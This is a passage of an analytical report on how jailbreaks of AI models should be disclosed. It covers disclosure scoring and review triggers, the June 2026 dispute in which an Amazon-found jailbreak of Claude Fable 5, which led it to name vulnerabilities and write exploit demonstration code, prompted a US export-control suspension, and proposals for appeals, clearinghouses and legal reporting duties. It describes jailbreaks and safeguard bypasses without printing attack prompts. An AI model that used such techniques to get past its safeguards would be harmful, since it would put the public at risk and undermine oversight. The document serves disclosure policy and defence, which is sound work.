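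Mosk found no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the firms with access, but not a moderate increase or decrease. Early access helped defenders find and fix more flaws, and it may reduce attacks later, but nobody has shown that yet. Defenders may also start finding flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, and most of these were still undisclosed.

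Heldt and colleagues compared how well AI models attack and repair software. The models scored higher at repair in two of the five private test environments and higher at attack in the other three. Nobody received a head start, so the study didn't test whether one works. In 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18 percent, another exploit worked after the defender had stopped the original one, so a defence may fail soon after it appears to succeed. Some intervals covered unfinished repairs, so the figure isn't a failure rate for finished patches.

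These results give only limited support for keeping jailbreaks private. The Glasswing firms received a tool for finding many flaws in code that vendors could patch. A developer who receives a private jailbreak report learns about one weakness and may be able to only partly mitigate it. Mosk could also count attacks because public catalogues list exploited software vulnerabilities, while evidence of jailbreak attacks is mostly in developers' private logs.

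In one respect, early notice could work better for hosted models than for software, because a chatbot's users don't have to install anything. Mosk couldn't see whether software users had installed the patches. The evidence therefore reasonably supports telling developers before the public. It doesn't support permanent silence, since the firms in Mosk's study were disclosing more flaws.

### Reopening the decision

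The table applies Failure-First's five reassessment triggers to a withheld jailbreak with a total score of 11 (3 for specificity, 3 for reproducibility, 2 for target scope and 3 for defence availability).

| Event | Effect on the example | Resulting tier |
|---|---|---|
| New defence | A partial mitigation lowers defence availability to 1, for a total of 9 | Coordinated disclosure |
| Independent publication | If specificity falls to 1, the total is 9 | Coordinated disclosure |
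| Wider deployment | Target scope rises to 3, for a total of 12 | Withhold |
| Incident | The total stays at 11, but researchers treat the finding as one tier lower | Coordinated disclosure |
| Twelve months pass | Researchers score the finding again | Depends on the new score |

When a new defence appears, researchers should have someone try to get around it before releasing the prompt. Repeating the original attack isn't enough, as the results from Heldt and colleagues show. If developers have tested a defence but not installed it, researchers have reason to contact them again, but not to release the prompt.

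Publication by another group weakens the case for withholding only to the extent that it reveals the same information. If the other group publishes a vague description, the researcher can discuss that description but should still withhold the prompt. If it publishes the full prompt, withholding it achieves very little, and the researcher can help more by explaining which systems are vulnerable and what their operators should do.

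Wider deployment raises the D-Score, which gives researchers more reason to withhold their findings just as more people start to depend on the vulnerable system. Withholding the attack details makes sense in this case. But if the new operators could turn off the risky feature, the researcher should treat wider deployment as a reason to publish a general warning.

When a researcher moves a withheld finding down one tier after an incident, they tell vendors, standards bodies and regulators, and later publish only the structural finding. Ideally, those groups should have known before anyone was hurt. A researcher who told nobody may also never learn about the incident, because the developer won't know to look for that technique in its logs.

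The twelve-month review is a backstop in case no other event prompts a review, or nobody notices one that should. Failure-First doesn't derive the interval from a rediscovery rate, but researchers could. To review a finding before the chance of rediscovery exceeds 25 percent, they should wait no longer than −ln(0.75)/r, where r is the rediscovery rate. That limit is just under six months at the illustrative 5 percent a month, and nearly five years at RAND's rate. If a publicly available AI model can find the vulnerability in an afternoon, the first review should come within days.

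## Who decides when the parties disagree

A severity score or disclosure tier settles a disagreement only if both sides accept the authority of whoever assigned it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. Nobody was responsible for resolving the dispute, and the government used its export control powers to force the model offline.

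### The jailbreak and the suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

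That week, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, which is how coordinated disclosure normally starts. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about every company's frontier models.

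The report may not have reached the government by accident. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

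The two sides also describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. Anthropic received a formal directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

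The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. Anthropic trained the classifier in close cooperation with the government and says it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

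When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. If those tests were right, the new classifier did little to limit attackers or make the public safer, though it may have been worth adding because it ended the suspension.

### Two accounts of severity

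Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On 12 June it said that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It objected that no company could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to all of them.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, made most of the government's public case. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner of both sides had broken the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Business Recorder quotes him as saying officials imposed the control "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

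Both accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic was describing what the jailbreak had produced while Sacks was describing what the safeguard was meant to block. Even if the output was trivial, it would still matter whether the same technique could produce something more dangerous. Anthropic's published tests show that other models could match what Amazon had obtained. They don't show how the technique performed on harder targets, although Anthropic says it exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

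Anthropic's account also changed. Its first statement didn't mention that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June, adding that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration. It still called the behaviour routine defensive work that its safeguards had blocked as a precaution. But Anthropic's later list of safeguards includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 is supposed to block. Anthropic should have mentioned the demonstration in its first statement, even though it may have been too simple to matter.

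The officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official says that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had openly acknowledged the risk at launch, and it maintains that the government explicitly approved the release.

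### What nobody has published

Outsiders still can't check most of this, because neither Amazon nor Anthropic has released the Amazon report. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who now runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research, and that defenders need AI models that can do this kind of work. She is well qualified to judge, but Anthropic chose her and she had no role in the government's decision.

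The government's analysis is also missing. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. The directive arrived about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, so any assessment of this jailbreak was probably quick. But the government had helped test the safeguards before the launch and may have drawn on that work.

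CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic's account. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment doesn't cover how severe the jailbreak was. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to see why the government required changes before lifting the control.

Officials also reportedly suspected a China-linked group of having used the same jailbreak. Financial Express, citing Semafor, says it was unclear what evidence they had, while Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter. This is the most important gap in the record, because the suspicion could justify a fast response even to a fairly weak jailbreak. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that it isn't clear how Anthropic resolved the government's concerns.

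### What a shared scale would have changed

Anthropic's draft severity scale appeared in July, too late for this dispute. On that scale, Anthropic's claim about the other models would have meant a capability gain of 0 and therefore a rating of CJS-0. The government's claim that the jailbreak opened up capabilities unique to Mythos would have meant a high capability gain.

With the scale, both sides would at least have known what they disagreed about. Whether eight other models can produce the same output is a factual question that a tester with Amazon's report and access to those models could probably have answered within a day or two. A dispute over whether a jailbreak is "narrow" or a "national security threat" could last much longer.

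But the draft doesn't name an outside assessor. Researchers submit jailbreaks to Anthropic, which reviews them. If Anthropic had announced a CJS-0 on 12 June, officials would have had no more reason to believe it than the company's statement. The score would have been credible only if someone the government trusted had repeated the tests and also tried the technique on harder targets.

Even if the parties had agreed on a score, they wouldn't have known what to do. Anthropic has promised to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, once it confirms their severity. Its example, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, sets a very high bar. The draft doesn't specify at what level a government should intervene.

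People can also agree on the danger and disagree about the response, because they bear different costs if they are wrong. Suppose someone who can suspend a model thinks there is a probability p that a jailbreak is dangerous. Let F be what a needless suspension would cost that person, and M what it would cost them to leave a dangerous model running. Suspension is the better choice for them if

p > F / (F + M)

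If a company would suffer equally from a needless suspension and a missed danger, its threshold for suspending the model is 50 percent. The threshold falls to 5 percent for an official who would suffer 19 times as much from a missed danger. If both put the probability of danger at 20 percent, the official suspends the model and the company leaves it running. These figures are invented, but the direction of the difference is realistic, because a company loses revenue during a suspension, while officials take much of the blame for an attack they could have prevented.

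Distrust between the two sides also had other causes. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier fight over military use of Anthropic's models, after which the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk. They also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government approved the list. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. A low score from a neutral tester would have made the directive harder to defend but might not have prevented it.

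Some critics don't want Anthropic to write the scale. Techzine warns of lock-in and regulatory capture if one developer creates the basis for rules that bind its competitors, and notes that OpenAI was not among the partners. The Frontier Model Forum's framework of November 2026 partly addresses this objection, since OpenAI helped found the Forum, but the scale is still written by the industry whose products it rates.

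### The finder, the developer and the outside reviewer

The finder knows the technique best and usually benefits if it is considered serious, since severe findings earn more money and attention. Amazon was unusual because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a financial interest in keeping quiet. That makes its alarm more credible, but not necessarily its estimate of the danger.

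Finders also differ in whom they can reach. Jassy spoke to a cabinet member within hours, and the model was offline the next day. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from xAI, although on the published evidence his chemical weapons jailbreak was the more dangerous finding. A process that accepts reports from anyone and rates them all by the same rules would help most with this.

The developer can reproduce a jailbreak fastest and check its own logs for misuse, so it should do the first assessment, but it shouldn't make the final decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. They add that developers use different, mostly private criteria, so a vulnerability that gets one company's top rating might barely concern another. Anthropic had recently raised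 $65 billion and filed to list its shares, so it had more at stake than most.

A developer can also choose which true facts to emphasise. On 12 June Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It didn't mention the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak for longer agent tasks, which CNAS says Anthropic had reported in the model's documentation. Both statements can be true, because a jailbreak can keep working through a long task without working on many kinds of request. But someone who read only the June statement would have had a more favourable impression of the model's security.

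An outside reviewer such as Moussouris has less reason to exaggerate in either direction. Her opinion didn't settle the dispute because only one side had asked for it, and because she saw the report but not any other information the government had. Outside review would work better if companies and the government agreed on a panel of reviewers before any dispute arose, and the government gave some of them security clearances. A disputed report could then go to a reviewer neither side had picked for that dispute.

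### Appeals and published statistics

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its rubric for severe jailbreaks, in enough detail for an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity to tell whether a finding qualifies. A finder who disagreed with the developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert applying the same rubric. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in its published statistics.

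The proposal is small enough that a company could adopt it in weeks. Publishing the rubric would show attackers which outputs the company considers most dangerous. That hardly matters for cyberattacks, since Anthropic has already published a long list of such outputs. For biological weapons, a very detailed rubric could be hazardous, so the developer might have to show the full version only to vetted experts.

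A larger gap in the appeals process is that only finders can use it. Finders have little reason to complain that a grade is too high, and the government wasn't the finder in June. The process would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute only if officials could also have appealed and had agreed to wait for the answer.

Published statistics would also need careful reading. A company that faces four appeals in a year and overrules the expert twice has an overrule rate of 50 percent, but four cases are too few to reveal much about its honesty. The number of reported jailbreaks depends on how many people are looking, so a company that pays well for reports and answers them promptly could appear less secure than one that ignores them. Time to fix is a better measure, though companies can shorten it by calling a partial mitigation a fix.

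### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to take over most of the process. It would accept reports all year and verify each submitter's identity. It would grade findings on a standard rubric and have outside specialists check those that seemed to qualify as severe. Then it would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. After the embargo ended, it would help finders publish, pay them from a developer-supported fund, and release figures on the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks for each model.

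A clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its main advantage is that no single company could suppress a finding. In the Fable 5 case, a clearinghouse could have run Amazon's technique on several companies' models and sent one assessment to Anthropic and the government. Officials could still have ignored the assessment, but they would have had better evidence than a phone call and a company's denial.

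A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Developers would keep their own copies, so the clearinghouse would be an additional target for thieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that it securely host shared datasets for training classifiers, which would make the collection bigger. The operators could reduce the risk by deleting working prompts once every affected developer has confirmed a fix, and keeping only a general description and a fingerprint. They couldn't do that for jailbreaks that nobody can fix, which thieves would want most.

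Simultaneous notification requires deciding who counts as affected. CERT/CC included the Chinese company DeepSeek when it reported two cross-vendor jailbreaks in 2025. A clearinghouse working closely with US security agencies might not be willing, or allowed, to send a Chinese developer a technique that also works on American models. If it left DeepSeek out, millions of people could keep using a model that the clearinghouse knew to be vulnerable.

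Verifying identities would keep out some bad actors but also some good ones. A clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports, as FLARE-AI does, and require identification only from people who want payment or access to other findings, which seems a sensible compromise. Funding is harder to fix, because a clearinghouse will be under some pressure to be lenient if the developers who pay for it can leave when they dislike its grades.

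### A standing government process

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a government process instead. CAISI and the NSA would meet model developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would then rate the severity on four axes, share the results within the government and authorise public disclosure.

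Testing across the industry is the most useful part, because it would have directly checked Anthropic's claim about other models. Government testers can also combine the technical results with secret intelligence, such as evidence that a foreign group is using a jailbreak, which no private clearinghouse could do reliably.

The Fable 5 case also shows why a developer might not trust the process. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the control, and the NSA had reportedly lobbied for a control before the launch. CAISI and the NSA could still assess a jailbreak fairly, but a company in Anthropic's position would want the test results in writing and a chance to respond to them. The CNAS proposal doesn't mention an appeal.

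Another objection is that intelligence agencies might exploit the flaws reported to them. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes a commentator who suspects that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command want to keep the software flaws Mythos can find for their own use. The author doesn't believe this explains the June directive, and there is no public evidence that it does. But the US government does keep some software flaws secret for spying, and a working jailbreak of a model that a foreign ministry relies on could be just as tempting. Requiring CAISI to send every report to the developer within a few days would remove most of the temptation. The NSA could advise on severity without the power to delay the report.

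The requirement to get permission before disclosing is the weakest part of the plan. CNAS doesn't say what would happen to a researcher who published without it. Herrera and Nolan note that US courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and a jailbreak prompt is usually just text. The government could probably ask for silence or make it a condition of payment, but a general duty to get permission would probably be challenged in court.

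Since the dispute, Anthropic has volunteered for something close to the CNAS process, promising to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, let them test new safeguards and models before release, and assign staff to work with them. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that path, which makes it hard to call the arrangement fully voluntary.

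Those tools may not be legally sound. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, yet restricted people from every country. Export rules have usually covered transfers of things like source code, but a person using Fable 5 sees only its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve the directive. Members of Congress who wrote to the department on 18 June relied on public accounts of what it had ordered (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

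### What the law requires

The export directive restricted access to the models, but it didn't require anyone to disclose the jailbreak or forbid anyone to publish it. Four other laws deal with reporting, but legislators wrote them with software bugs or actual harm in mind, so few jailbreak findings clearly fall under them.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Does it cover a jailbreak that has harmed nobody? |
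|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rules on network product vulnerabilities | Companies that provide network products | Learning of a vulnerability | Unclear, since the rules don't mention AI models |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Active exploitation of a vulnerability, or a severe security incident | Only if attackers are already using it |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | No |
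| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | No |

Of the four sets of rules, only China's, in force since September 2021, restrict publication by researchers. Companies must report a vulnerability in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Finders generally may not publish before the company has a remedy, may not release tools made for exploiting the flaw, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in a network product, a researcher in China could report one to both DeepSeek and Anthropic, but sending it to CERT/CC might be illegal. Mosk notes that researchers elsewhere can publish flaws in Chinese software through independent bodies without the vendor's cooperation.

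The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties begin on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The Act covers installed software and the online services that software needs to work. A chatbot available only through a website may therefore fall outside the Act, while the same company's phone app may be covered. Even if the chatbot is covered, a paying customer who jailbreaks it to write malware only loosely fits the Act's definition of exploitation, which requires a malicious actor to use the flaw in a system without the system owner's permission.

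Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks and reduce systemic risks, so they can't ignore jailbreaks. But they have to report to the authorities only after a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Its definition of such an incident covers catastrophic harm that has occurred, injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The definition doesn't cover a researcher's demonstration that a model will explain how to make a weapon.

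Based on what Amazon and Anthropic have made public, neither SB 53 nor the two EU laws would have required either company to report the Fable 5 jailbreak to a government. The Cyber Resilience Act might have applied if officials were right that a China-linked group had used the technique, and if the Act's reporting duty had begun three months earlier. Even then, only a manufacturer that knew about the attacks would have had to file a report, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned them.
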